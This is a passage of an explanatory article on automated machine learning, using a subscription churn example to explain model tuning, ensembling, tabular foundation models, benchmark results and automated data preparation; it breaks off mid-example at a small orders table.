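# Automated Machine Learning (AutoML): What It Automates and What It Means for the Size of Data Science Teams

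## What building a predictive model involves, and what AutoML means

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds predictive models from data with little human work. A predictive model is a rule that a computer derives from past cases and applies to new ones, for example, to predict which borrowers will default or which turbines will fail. Data scientists, who frame, build and check these models, once did nearly all of this work by hand. In the early 2010s, AutoML automated the choice and adjustment of the learning method. The term now covers almost every step from raw data to a model in daily use. Whether AutoML lets a company manage with fewer data scientists depends on what their work consists of.

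A company that sells monthly subscriptions to a music service loses some customers every month, which marketers call churn. The company would like to know who is likely to cancel next, so that its support staff can contact them first. This example resembles the case of KKBox, an Asian streaming service that opened its records to a data competition in 2018. Researchers still work with those records.

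The steps from raw data to a model in use form a pipeline, and people in several professions share the work. Kreuzberger, Kühl and Hirschl (2023), in *Machine Learning Operations (MLOps)*, used 27 research articles and eight interviews with practitioners to list who does what. Among the roles they list, a business expert sets the goal, and a data engineer builds the systems that collect and prepare the data. A data scientist turns the goal into a prediction problem and builds the model, and a machine learning engineer puts the model into service and keeps it running. In a small firm, one person may do all of this except set the goal.

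### From a business goal to a table

An algorithm cannot learn from a goal like "reduce cancellations", so the data scientist and the business expert have to agree on a definition that a computer can calculate. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) divides such a definition into an outcome, the period over which to measure it, and the lead time, meaning how far ahead the prediction must come. For example, "customer engagement" might become the number of visits to a website in one week. The music company could use KKBox's own outcome, which counts a customer as having left if no new subscription starts within 30 days after the old one expires.

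How the prediction question is defined can change the result considerably. Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How Early Is Early Enough?*, used the KKBox records to test how long a company must observe new customers before it can predict who will leave. They scored their models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen customer who left above a randomly chosen customer who stayed (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In one version, they fixed the group of customers and the period in which a departure counted, and the score rose by 0.021 as the observation period grew from 7 to 120 days. In another, they used the same 17 input columns but predicted at each date which of the remaining customers would leave before day 180. The score then fell from 0.899 at day 7 to 0.821 at day 45, and recovered only to 0.849 by day 120. Both questions are legitimate, but a support team deciding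 on day 45 whom to call needs the second.

The data engineer and the data scientist then find the data. KKBox had customer profiles, payment records and about 30 gigabytes of daily listening logs, which someone must join into one table with a row for each customer. Data arranged this way, with a row for each case and a column for each fact about it, is called tabular data. The data engineer writes the cleaning rules, such as what to do with a missing age, a duplicate payment or a date in the wrong format. One column, the target, holds the quantity to predict, here whether the customer left, and filling it in takes judgement. Han and colleagues rebuilt this column from the payment records because the competition's expiry dates contained a known leak. Their labels matched the official ones for 92.1% of the customers in both sets, and they attributed the mismatches mostly to the two methods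 counting from different dates.

The remaining columns are features, the inputs from which the model predicts. The data scientist and the data engineer design them together. In their main version, Han and colleagues used 48 features: 6 from the profiles, 11 from the payments (such as price, plan and whether renewal is automatic) and 31 from the listening logs (such as the number of active days and the trend in listening). If a feature contains something the company could know only after the customer had left, the model suffers from target leakage, which means it performs very well in tests but fails in use.

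### Training, overfitting and held-out data

Suppose the company has records of 1,250 past customers, 100 of whom cancelled. The data scientist sets aside 250 of these records, including 20 from customers who cancelled, and doesn't use them until the end. The data scientist then uses the other 1,000 to start modelling.

A decision tree is a simple choice of model. It uses a chain of yes-or-no questions (is automatic renewal off? fewer than five active days this month?) to sort customers into groups, and assigns each group its cancellation rate. During training, the learning algorithm chooses the questions and their thresholds from the data. The tree's maximum depth, the number of questions allowed in a row, is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone fixes before training starts. The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of the result, because a model that predicts everyone will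 stay is right for 92% of these customers but useless to the support team. A ranking score such as ROC-AUC avoids this problem.

A very deep tree can keep splitting customers until each is in a group of one. It then reproduces the training data perfectly but has learned almost nothing about other customers, a problem called overfitting. *Cross-validation*, part of the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of a model that only repeats the labels it has seen. Such a model scores perfectly on old data but cannot predict new cases. To avoid this, modelers judge a model on held-out data, which played no part in its training.

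The data scientist could train on 800 of the 1,000 customers and test on the remaining 200. But those 200 include only about 16 cancellers, and a few odd ones would shift the score. So the data scientist divides the 1,000 into five groups of 200, trains five times on four of the groups, and tests each time on the group left out. This is five-fold cross-validation. If a tree of depth 5 scores 0.80, 0.84, 0.82, 0.79 and 0.85, its estimate is the average, 0.82. The same exercise for three depths might come out like this (the figures are invented, the pattern is typical):

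| Maximum depth | Score on the training customers | Average score on held-out customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The shallow tree underfits, missing real patterns, and the deep one overfits, memorising the training data. Depth 5 scores best. Those three rows took 15 training runs. Trying four values of a second hyperparameter would raise that to 60, and a second type of model would need more runs of its own. The work is dull and repetitive and ends in a clear score, which is much of the reason automation started here.

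The next step is to test the model on the 250 untouched customers. Depth 5 won partly on merit and perhaps partly on luck, so its score of 0.82 is probably a little too high. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed a large body of tuning experiments and found that this second layer of overfitting is more common than researchers had assumed, though it is usually mild and only occasionally severe. The risk deserves attention in software that tries hundreds of settings where a person would try ten. Having plenty of data reduces it. Han and colleagues had more than a million customers in their main version, with about 17,000 cancellers in each of the five groups, and their ROC-AUC varied between groups by no more than about 0.002.

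Even when a model's score is sound, someone must decide whether it is good enough for the business. *The Technological Emergence of AutoML* (Scriven, Kedziora et al., 2022) gives the example of a firm worried about churn that settles on a precision of 85%, meaning that 85 of every 100 customers the model flags really would leave. The right figure depends on what a phone call costs and what a lost subscriber is worth, and the business expert knows both better than the data scientist does. In the KKBox case, the overall score overstated how well the model worked for the customers the support team should be calling. Price, plan and renewal type alone gave a score of 0.878 over all customers, without any listening data. Among customers who renew by hand, who were 28% of the total but 86.6% of those who left, the same columns scored only 0.63, and adding 120 days of listening data raised that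 to 0.71.

### Putting the model to work

The machine learning engineer, often with software engineers, turns the approved model and all the data preparation before it into a program that runs unattended. At the music company, the program might score every customer overnight and send the support desk a list of the 500 riskiest in the morning. Other uses need an answer within a fraction of a second, which requires a different technical setup.

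After that, someone has to monitor the model. When the company raises its prices or launches an annual plan, customers behave differently and last year's rule becomes less accurate, which is called drift. In the set-up that Kreuzberger and colleagues describe, a monitoring program compares predictions with results and starts a new round of training when the difference passes a set threshold. Under KKBox's definition of churn, the company can check a prediction only 30 days after the subscription expires.

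### The narrow and the broad sense of AutoML

In its narrow sense, AutoML takes over the middle of this pipeline. A person supplies a finished table with a target column, and the software tries out learning algorithms and their settings (hyperparameters), scores them on held-out data and returns the best. This form of AutoML goes back to *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012). Until then, researchers had treated choosing an algorithm and tuning its settings as separate problems. Thornton and colleagues treated the choice of algorithm as one more setting and ran a single search over all 39 classification methods in Weka, a free machine learning package. On 21 standard datasets, the search often did much better than the usual methods of selection and tuning. Thornton and colleagues hoped it would help people without expertise find a suitable model.

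Companies followed later in the decade. Amazon launched SageMaker, a commercial service with some AutoML functions, in late 2017, and Google launched Cloud AutoML in early 2018. IBM, Microsoft, DataRobot and H2O sold similar products. De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Data Science*, think model building was automated first because its tasks are precisely specified and depend little on knowledge of the particular business. Framing the question is harder to specify precisely and depends more on that knowledge.

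Meanwhile, the meaning of "AutoML" broadened. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, trace how developers who had set out to remove people from tuning and model selection soon found that data preparation and feature building mattered just as much to the result. They use "AutoML" in the broad sense, for automation at any stage from preparation to monitoring. Recent descriptions still fall between the narrow and broad senses. For example, *Designing Accessible and Rigorous ML Experiments* (2026) describes systems that automate parts of algorithm selection, preprocessing, pipeline search and tuning. A vendor who promises to "automate machine learning" may therefore mean one stage of the music company's pipeline or all of them.

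Karmaker and colleagues proposed a seven-level scale for classifying AutoML systems. The table lists the levels and adds the work that people would still have to do on the cancellation model at each one.

| Level | What the software does | Examples they give | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond running code | Python, C++ | Write everything, including the learning algorithm |
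| 1 | Fits one ready-made algorithm | A basic decision tree program | Everything except the fitting |
| 2 | Fits many algorithms, and offers tuning and comparison as separate tools | scikit-learn, Weka | Decide what to try |
| 3 | Chooses and tunes the algorithm in one go | Auto-WEKA, DataRobot, H2O | Define "cancelled", build the table and the features, explain the result |
| 4 | Also builds features | ML Bazaar, RapidMiner | Define "cancelled", label the customers, explain the result |
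| 5 | Also labels the training cases | ComposeML with a level 4 system | Frame the question, explain the result |
| 6 | Also frames the question and recommends what to do with the answer | None at the time | State the goal |

On their account, a business expert has no direct access to the tools at level 3, can interact with them a little at level 4, and works comfortably only from level 5. That is hard to reconcile with the hopes of Thornton and colleagues, whose own system is at level 3. The scale itself is limited because it records only whether software performs each task, not how well. It also has no level that depends on data cleaning, deployment or monitoring, so a product could reach the top level and still leave the music company with uncleaned logs and an unmonitored model.

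Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents*, look at a newer type of system, language models that carry out data work with software tools, and grade it instead by who is in charge. At level 1 the model suggests and a person does the rest, at level 2 it carries out steps inside a workflow that people designed, and at level 3 it designs the workflow while people supervise. Above level 3, people no longer supervise. In early 2026 they placed the most advanced systems just short of level 3. This measure may be more useful for thinking about team size, since a company can automate every stage and still need someone to answer for the result.

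### What AutoML is not

MLOps, short for machine learning operations, is the engineering practice of deploying models and maintaining them in use. It can be confused with AutoML because it also involves a lot of automation. In the MLOps scheme of Kreuzberger and colleagues, drift triggers retraining, but the algorithm and its settings come from the data scientist's earlier experiments, with at most some readjustment. An AutoML system would choose them itself. The two overlap when AutoML is defined broadly to include deployment and monitoring.

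A dashboard is easier to tell apart from a predictive model because it makes no predictions. It shows the company how many customers left last month, by plan or by city.

Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot come closer, because they produce the same code a data scientist would write. The data scientist asks for a few lines that join the payment records to the listening logs, reads and runs them, and decides what to do next. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) distinguish assistants, where the person determines the sequence of steps, from agents, which determine their own. Since 2024 researchers have built agents for whole pipelines, using language models that write, run and revise code in a loop. An early one, AutoML-Agent, coordinates data processing, feature building, training and checking. *AgentX* (2026) notes that people still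 largely specify the task and the measure of success for such systems.

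## Choosing, tuning and combining models

Software is now very good at trying out learning algorithms and their settings, the repetitive part of a data scientist's work. The methods differ mainly in how they use limited computing time, and the newest use very little of it on the table being modeled.

### The selection and tuning problem

Thornton and colleagues, who built Auto-WEKA, wrote the whole task down as one problem: combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation, or CASH. An AutoML system has to find

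$$A^*, \lambda^* \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of available algorithms, and $A^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th one on it, say the decision tree.
- $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the set of all settings that this algorithm accepts, and $\lambda$ is one choice from the set, such as a depth of 5 with at least ten customers in each group. $A^{(j)}_{\lambda}$ is the algorithm run with that choice.
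- $k$ is the number of groups in the cross-validation, five in the music company's case. $D^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ holds the 800 customers used for training in round $i$, and $D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ holds the 200 left out.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on the customers left out. One minus the ROC-AUC would do.
- The sum and the factor $1/k$ average the losses over the rounds. "Argmin" means the combination for which this average is smallest, and $A^*$ and $\lambda^*$ are the names of the winning algorithm and its settings.

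The tree of depth 5 had an average score of 0.82, so its average loss is 0.18. Any other entry in $\mathcal{A}$ with a lower average loss would replace it.

Gradient-boosted trees were for many years the models most likely to perform best on tables. Gradient boosting builds hundreds of small trees one after another, each correcting some of the error the earlier ones left. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are the best-known programs for it. Users choose the number of trees, their depth, the learning rate (how much of the remaining error each new tree tries to correct) and several other settings.

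Solving the formula takes a lot of computation because nobody can write the average loss as a function of the settings and find its lowest point with calculus. Finding the loss for even one combination of settings requires training $k$ models. Some settings are numbers and others are choices from a list, and many exist only for certain algorithms. A nearest-neighbour method, for example, has no depth setting. Auto-WEKA had to choose among 39 classification methods, as well as 3 search methods and 8 evaluation methods for discarding useless features.

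### Searching for good settings

The obvious approach is grid search, which tries every combination of a few values for each setting. With five values for each of six settings, this gives 15,625 combinations, or 78,125 training runs under five-fold cross-validation. Random search draws combinations at random and stops when time runs out. It usually does better than a grid for the same number of runs, because only a few settings matter much and nobody knows beforehand which. For example, if there are two settings and only the learning rate has any effect, a three-by-three grid tests three learning rates three times each, while nine random draws test nine different ones.

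The number of random draws needed does not depend on the number of settings. Sixty draws have a 95% chance of including at least one combination from the best 5%, since $1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.954$. That combination can still be noticeably worse than the best one, and random search does not use the results of early runs to improve later ones.

Bayesian optimisation, the technique behind Auto-WEKA, does use them. It proceeds as follows:

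1. The system trains and scores a handful of combinations.
2. It fits a second, cheap model to these results, which predicts the loss for any untried combination and estimates how uncertain the prediction is. Researchers call this second model the surrogate.
3. It searches the surrogate for the combination most worth trying, which takes very little time because no real training is involved.
4. It trains the real model with that combination, adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

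A common measure of whether a combination is worth trying in step 3 is expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best loss so far, counting any failure to beat it as zero. Suppose the best loss so far is 0.18. For combination A, the surrogate predicts 0.17 with near certainty, so the expected improvement is 0.01. For combination B, it predicts 0.14 or 0.26 with equal probability. B's average of 0.20 is worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is half of 0.04, or 0.02, so the system tries B first. The search therefore explores uncertain regions as well as refining good ones. The main drawback of Bayesian optimisation is that each step must wait for the previous result, so a hundred machines speed up random search a hundredfold but Bayesian optimisation by much less.

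Both methods train every combination in full, including the poor ones, whereas successive halving stops those early. For example, suppose there are 27 combinations and a full training run takes 27 units of compute. If the full model has 540 trees, one unit is 20 trees. After each round, the system keeps the best third of the combinations and triples the compute each one may use.

| Round | Combinations | Units for each | Units in the round |
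|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The total is 108 units, against 729 for training all 27 in full. If the software can resume a paused run and add trees to it, the total drops to 81. (Strictly this is "successive thirding", but the name comes from the version that drops half each time.)

Successive halving relies on early results predicting late ones, and sometimes they don't. A boosted model with a low learning rate is behind after 20 trees and may be ahead after 540, but by then the method has dropped it. A refinement called Hyperband reduces this risk by running successive halving several times, sometimes with many combinations and very small first rounds, and sometimes with few combinations and long first rounds. The choice of unit also matters. With a large table, the unit can be a share of the rows, but one twenty-seventh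 of the music company's 1,000 customers is 37 people, about three of whom cancelled, and a ranking based on three cancellations is close to noise.

Data scientists usually draw on what worked in earlier projects. Auto-sklearn, which researchers at the University of Freiburg released in 2015, does the same with stored search results. Its developers ran a long search on each of 140 public datasets and stored the best settings for each. Given a new table, auto-sklearn calculates figures such as the number of rows, the share of missing values and the balance between the classes. It finds the 25 stored datasets with the most similar figures, tries their best settings first and then continues with Bayesian optimisation. The match is only a rough guide, because tables with similar figures can contain quite different patterns. In a later version the developers replaced the matching with one fixed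 list of settings, chosen so that at least one of them does well on almost any table.

### Combining models instead of choosing one

Every search produces dozens of trained models that score almost as well as the best one. An ensemble combines their predictions. If three models are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Real models tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so the gain is smaller, but combining different algorithms nearly always helps a little.

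Erickson, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *AutoGluon-Tabular*, went further and made combination the main method, with search in a minor role. AutoGluon is an open-source AutoML system from Amazon that needs one line of code. It combines models by stacking them in layers, which on Han and colleagues' 48 features would work like this, assuming ten types of model and five-fold cross-validation:

1. AutoGluon trains ten types of model, among them boosted trees, random forests (averages of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the data) and neural networks, mostly with preset settings.
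2. It trains each type five times, each time leaving out one group of customers, so that for every customer there is a prediction from a copy that never saw that customer's outcome.
3. It adds these ten predictions to the table as new columns, which makes 58.
4. It trains a second layer of models on the 58 columns. These models can discover, for example, that the neural network is more reliable than the trees for customers who renew by hand.
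5. It combines the last layer by a weighted average, choosing the weights on held-out data.

Step 2 is essential. If the new columns held predictions for rows the models were trained on, those predictions would look almost perfect in training, and the second layer would learn to rely on memorised answers.

The two layers take a total of 100 training runs, a number fixed in advance. Erickson and colleagues found that this was a better use of a given training time than looking for the single best model. Experienced contestants in data competitions already knew most of these tricks, and AutoGluon put them into one program that applies them automatically. The disadvantages appear after training, when every prediction has to pass through many models and a support manager who asks why a customer is on the list gets a much less direct answer than a single tree would give.

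### Searching for the design of a neural network

Neural architecture search applies the same idea to the structure of a neural network: how many layers it has, what kind, how wide they are and how they connect. In an early example from 2016, Google researchers trained 12,800 candidate networks for image recognition on 800 graphics processors over about four weeks. Later methods train one large network that contains all the candidates, so that they share trained weights, and this cut the search to about a day on a single processor. Every method depends on a search space that people define first, and it cannot find a kind of layer that they left out. Engineers commonly fix the overall skeleton and the list of permitted operations, and the search only fills in a small repeating block. Several groups found that random search inside a well-designed space came close to much more elaborate methods,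 which suggests that much of the quality came from the people who designed the space.

### Tabular foundation models

The methods above start from scratch on each new table. A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained once on a very large number of tables, after which it can predict on a new table without further training. The music company would give it the 1,000 customers whose outcomes are known, along with the current subscribers, and it would predict the outcome for every subscriber in one pass through the network. The model uses the labelled rows as context, much as a language model uses examples in a prompt.

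Most of the training tables are artificial. Angebault, Atienza and colleagues (2026), in *Seldon TFM family*, describe the usual recipe, which they followed for the company Neuralk-AI's models. For each table, a program draws a random graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. It calculates each variable from its predecessors with a randomly chosen function, which may be linear, smooth or step-like, and picks some variables as features and one as the target. It deletes cells from half of the tables, because real tables have gaps, and discards tables whose target cannot be predicted. The network is then trained to predict the labels of some rows in each table from the other rows, whose labels it is given. After enough tables, it has learned a general procedure for making predictions from labelled rows.

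In mathematical terms the network approximates

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\, p(\phi \mid D)\, d\phi$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled rows, $x^*$ holds the features of a new customer and $y^*$ is that customer's unknown outcome. Each $\phi$ is one possible rule that could have produced the table, and $p(\phi \mid D)$ is how plausible the rule is given the labelled rows. The integral averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by plausibility. If there were only two rules, one predicting a 70% chance of cancelling with a plausibility of 0.8 and the other predicting 20% with a plausibility of 0.2, the answer would be 60%. No one can calculate the integral exactly for a realistic collection of rules, so the network learns to estimate it directly. Since the network averages over many rules, the user has no tree depth to choose.

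The approximation is good for tables that resemble the artificial ones, but it can fail on others. Angebault and colleagues built a table with eight yes-or-no columns, in which the target depended on whether the number of yeses was even or odd, and flipped 5% of the labels. The best possible accuracy was 95.4%. Their two models and one competitor reached it, and another came close. Kumo-Tabular, one of the strongest models on ordinary data, reached only 67.4%, and the rest scored between 50.8% and 63.3%.

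Tuning has therefore moved from the user to the developer, who does it once for everybody. In *TabAbax*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) spent roughly 2,700 to 3,500 GPU hours training their model. They found that, for predicting numbers, better artificial tables helped more than any other change they made. Designing those tables takes skill, but only a few dozen teams in the world need to do it.

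The best-known line of these models is TabPFN, from Prior Labs, whose founders include Frank Hutter, one of the researchers behind Auto-WEKA. The maximum number of rows TabPFN can handle has grown a thousandfold within a few years.

| Release | Rows | Features |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (January 2025) | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 (November 2025) | 50,000 at release, 100,000 in later reports | 2,000 |
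| TabPFN-3 (May 2026) | 1,000,000, 100,000 or 1,000 | 200, 2,000 or 20,000 respectively |
| TabPFN-3.5 (September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

*TabPFN-2.5* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2025) reported that one pass of its model matched AutoGluon 1.4 after four hours of tuning, even though AutoGluon's ensemble included the previous TabPFN. The paper on the next release, *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026), treated the size limit as a trade-off between rows and columns, so the table gives three pairs of limits. In *TabPFN-3.5*, the developers, Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), say the current version can take a million rows and 6,000 features at the same time. The software accepts up to 20,000 features, according to its download page on PyPI, *TabPFN*.

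TabPFN-3.5 needs a graphics processor for large datasets, and on an ordinary processor it stops at 5,000 rows unless the user overrides the limit. By default it rereads the whole training table for every prediction request, so scoring 100 customers one at a time takes almost 100 times as long as scoring them together. Users can avoid this by storing the processed table in memory. The licence may be the bigger obstacle for a business. Anyone may download the model and test it on their own data, but using its outputs in commercial decisions requires a paid agreement. Without one, the music company could measure how well the model ranks its customers but could not use that ranking to decide whom to call. Neuralk-AI's small model, Seldon-Mini, has a less strict licence that allows internal business use.

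Prior Labs also sells a version, TabPFN-3.5-Thinking, that uses extra computing time on each table to make better predictions. The company has not published how it works.

### How good the results are

For several years the AutoML Benchmark was the standard comparison of AutoML systems. In *AMLB* (2022), Pieter Gijsbers and colleagues ran nine systems on 104 public tasks, of which 71 were classification (predicting a category such as "left" or "stayed") and 33 were regression (predicting a number such as next month's revenue). Every system had the same hardware and the same one-hour or four-hour budget, and was scored using ten-fold cross-validation. They also recorded how long each system took to make predictions and how often it crashed. AutoGluon had the best average rank for accuracy, but the most accurate systems tended to predict slowly. These results are now dated because they predate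 the strong tabular foundation models.

TabArena has since become the main public leaderboard for tabular data. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) picked 51 datasets by hand out of 1,053 and ran 16 types of model on them, in about 25 million training runs that took some 15 years of computing time. Of the tasks, 30 have two classes, 8 have more than two and 13 are regression (*Position*, 2026). Testing is nested, with one set of splits used to choose the settings and a separate set to measure the result. When the leaderboard opened, neural networks and the foundation models for small data performed as well as gradient-boosted trees or better. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues also found that a method performs at its best only when versions of it with different settings are combined into an ensemble.

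The leaderboard rates methods using Elo, a system from chess. It compares every pair of methods on each dataset, and the method with the better prediction wins. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the comparisons, and a lead of 400 means about 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of exactly 1,000. These are some of the 99 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for late October 2026.

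| Method | How it is used | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Foundation model, no tuning | 1,957 |
| LimiX-2 | Foundation model, no tuning | 1,948 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model, no tuning | 1,859 |
| RealMLP | Neural network, tuned and ensembled | 1,476 |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees, tuned and ensembled | 1,411 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees, tuned and ensembled | 1,400 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees, default settings | 1,361 |
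| Random forest | Default settings | 1,000 |

Kumo-Tabular's lead over the best boosted trees corresponds to winning about 96% of the time. By 16 November a newer version of LimiX-2 had taken the lead with 1,998 points, ahead of Kumo-Tabular with 1,971, and Neuralk-AI's Seldon was fourth with 1,904. Seldon's margin of error overlaps those of the three entries above it, so the order at the top is not settled. Five of TabArena's seven founding researchers now work for Prior Labs, but other companies' models hold the top places.

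How often a method wins does not show by how much. Jäger and colleagues also report improvability, the share of a method's error that would disappear if the user switched to the best method for each dataset. For tuned and ensembled LightGBM, it averages 16.4%. If that held for the music company, switching to the best method would raise a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to about 0.85. A support desk would notice the difference but would still call many people who had no intention of leaving. Improvability also exaggerates differences on datasets that several methods predict almost perfectly, because a tiny absolute gap is then a large share of the remaining error.

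In the same tables, tuning and ensembling raised XGBoost from 1,203 to 1,352 points, a worthwhile gain. CatBoost, whose defaults were already good, rose only from 1,355 to 1,394, while its training time per 1,000 rows grew from about 6 seconds to more than 1,300. TabPFN-3.5 took under 2 seconds and scored 1,866. In these tests it also beat AutoGluon 1.6, which ran in a four-hour mode, by 130 points in a fifth of the time. AutoGluon still scored far higher than any single tuned model of the older kind, and every method in the top ten was either an untuned foundation model or a highly optimised AutoML system. So data scientists have little reason left to spend days choosing and tuning models for a clean table of moderate size.

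TabArena covers tables of up to about 100,000 training rows, split at random. Many business tables are larger, or are used for predictions that a random split does not represent. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) introduces BeyondArena, a harder collection of 142 datasets with between 100 and a million training rows. Some have a temporal split, where the model trains on the past and predicts the future. Others have a grouped split, where the model predicts for a new group, such as a hospital or country absent from its training data. The foundation models tested did best on small tables with random splits. Older methods (boosted trees and neural networks trained on the table itself) still did better on grouped data and on large data.

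TabPFN-3.5 appeared three months later and narrowed the gap. Jäger and colleagues rank it first overall on BeyondArena, but tuned and ensembled neural networks kept the highest scores on grouped, temporal and large datasets. After leaving out tables above 100,000 rows, they found that TabPFN-3.5 matched those networks on grouped and temporal datasets. In the October figures from Cheng and colleagues, the leading foundation model had 1,405 points on BeyondArena's classification tasks and the best boosted trees had 1,169. At that difference, the foundation model would beat the trees about 80% of the time, a smaller lead than on TabArena.

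KKBox's data would be difficult in both respects. The main version that Han and colleagues used has more than a million customers, slightly above TabPFN-3.5's stated limit, and a real churn model must predict the future from the past. A company with such data would do well to test a tuned neural network and boosted trees alongside the foundation model, and an AutoML system can run those tests.

### AutoML against human contestants

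Leaderboards compare programs with each other, while Kaggle, a website that hosts data competitions, can be used to compare them with people. An organiser publishes a training table and a second table without the answers, contestants upload predictions for the second table, and the site ranks the contestants.

In 2020 Erickson and colleagues tested AutoGluon, a program that needed one line of code, on 50 tasks from finished Kaggle competitions and an earlier edition of the AutoML Benchmark. In two popular competitions, its predictions after four hours of training on the raw data would have beaten 99% of the participating data scientists, who had worked on the problems for weeks or months. The result is striking, but it covers only two competitions, and many Kaggle entrants are beginners.

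By 2024 the best contestants were using AutoGluon themselves. The release notes for AutoGluon's *Version 1.2.0* list top-three finishes by its users in 15 of that year's 18 tabular competitions, including seven first places. The competitions averaged more than 1,000 teams. In 2023 AutoGluon had contributed to one first and one second place. Kaggle also held an AutoML Grand Prix in 2024 with $75,000 in prizes, and all three leading teams used AutoGluon. Two AutoGluon developers led the second-placed team. According to the developers, experts achieved these results using AutoGluon with other tools, and often built features and tuned settings by hand.

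The 2020 and 2024 results therefore measure different things. In 2020, the software competed alone against people and beat nearly all of them twice. In 2024, people with the software competed against other people, many of whom also had it, and the winners were experts who added their own work to it. Much of that work was on features, which AutoML systems can only partly build.

Contests and leaderboards also begin late in the pipeline. Someone has already collected the data and joined it into tables, filled in the target, chosen the measure of success and set aside data for a fair test. MLE-bench, which tests language-model agents on Kaggle competitions, has the same limits. In TabArena's Bank Customer Churn dataset, for example, someone at the bank has already decided what "churn" means. The music company would have to decide that for itself. Specialists can also make mistakes when preparing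 data, as the leak in KKBox's expiry dates showed.

Even the right way to split the data depends on how the company will use the model. Purucker and colleagues give the example of two people with the same table of card transactions. One wants to find past frauds for investigators to follow up, so a random split is right, because the cases to be judged come from the same period as the training data. The other wants to block new frauds as they happen and needs a split by time, because a random split would make the model look better than it would be in use. No AutoML system could determine from the table alone which split is right.

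Purucker and colleagues did this sort of work for every dataset in BeyondArena. Four curators reviewed 1,128 candidates and kept 142. They rejected most of the others because the datasets were duplicates, did not represent a real application or had never been meant for prediction. They had to build features for some of the datasets they kept before the table matched the original task. They also tried using AI agents for part of the review, with limited success.

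## Preparing the data beforehand and running the model afterwards

Once the music company has a single table with one row per customer, an AutoML system can prepare it for a learning algorithm with little help. People still do most of the work of producing that table, even with the language-model agents of 2026. After modelling, the software lets a user deploy the model in a few clicks, but someone has to keep feeding it data and decide what to do when its accuracy falls.

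### Getting a table ready for an algorithm

Most learning algorithms accept only numbers, so an AutoML system begins by working out what each column holds. It usually applies simple rules, treating text that can be read as dates as dates, text with a few repeating values as categories, and numbers as quantities. These rules would misread the city column in KKBox's customer profiles, which holds code numbers. The software would treat city 22 as larger than city 4 unless the user corrected it. KKBox also warned contestants that the age column runs from -7000 to 2015, which a check of column types would miss because these are valid numbers.

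The next step is to handle missing values, usually by filling in the column's average, or its most frequent value if the column holds categories, and adding a yes-or-no column that marks which values were missing. The extra column can matter more than the filled-in value, since customers who never gave their age may behave differently from those who did. Boosted trees often don't need missing values filled in, because at each question the algorithm tries sending customers with a missing value down each branch and keeps the better choice.

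None of these methods can establish why a value is missing. If a customer has no listening minutes for 3 March, perhaps the customer didn't listen, and the right value is zero. Or perhaps the logging server was down, and a zero would make an outage look like a loss of interest.

Categories have to become numbers too. One-hot encoding gives every category its own yes-or-no column, which suits four subscription plans but not 5,000 postcodes. Target encoding replaces each category with the average target of its members, so a postcode where 12% of customers cancelled becomes 0.12. A postcode whose only customer cancelled would get 1.00, which gives the model the answer, so software pulls the codes of small groups towards the overall rate. If it adds ten imaginary customers who cancelled at the overall rate of 8%, that postcode gets (1 + 10 × 0.08) / 11, or about 0.16. Good software also calculates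 each customer's code from other customers only.

Open-source tools differ in how much data preparation they do. *A Survey of Evaluating AutoML and Automated Feature Engineering Tools* (Dissanayake, Navarathna and colleagues, 2025) found that most of them encode categories, and that AutoGluon, auto-sklearn, PyCaret and H2O handle missing values well. Auto-WEKA does little preparation, and some tools leave the cleaning to the user. Before testing four tools on seven public datasets, Dissanayake and colleagues removed duplicates and irrelevant columns themselves. They also filled in missing values, because one of the four tools, TPOT, could not handle them. Public datasets are much tidier than company records, so this test was a favourable case.

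### Features from linked tables

The most useful features often come from other tables. The music company's orders table has one row per purchase, while the model needs one row per customer, so someone has to summarise the orders. Deep feature synthesis, an algorithm that researchers at MIT introduced in 2015, does this automatically. The open-source library Featuretools implements it. It works as follows:

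1. The user declares the tables, the column that links them (here the customer number) and the column that gives the time of each event.
2. The user sets a cut-off date, the day on which the company would have made the prediction. The software ignores every later row.
3. For each customer, the software collects the matching orders and applies a standard list of operations to them, such as count, sum, average and time since the last event.

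Suppose the orders table looks like this:

| Customer | Date of order | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 April | 10 |
| A | 4 May | 10 |
| A | 5 June | 16 |
| B | 12 April | 10 |
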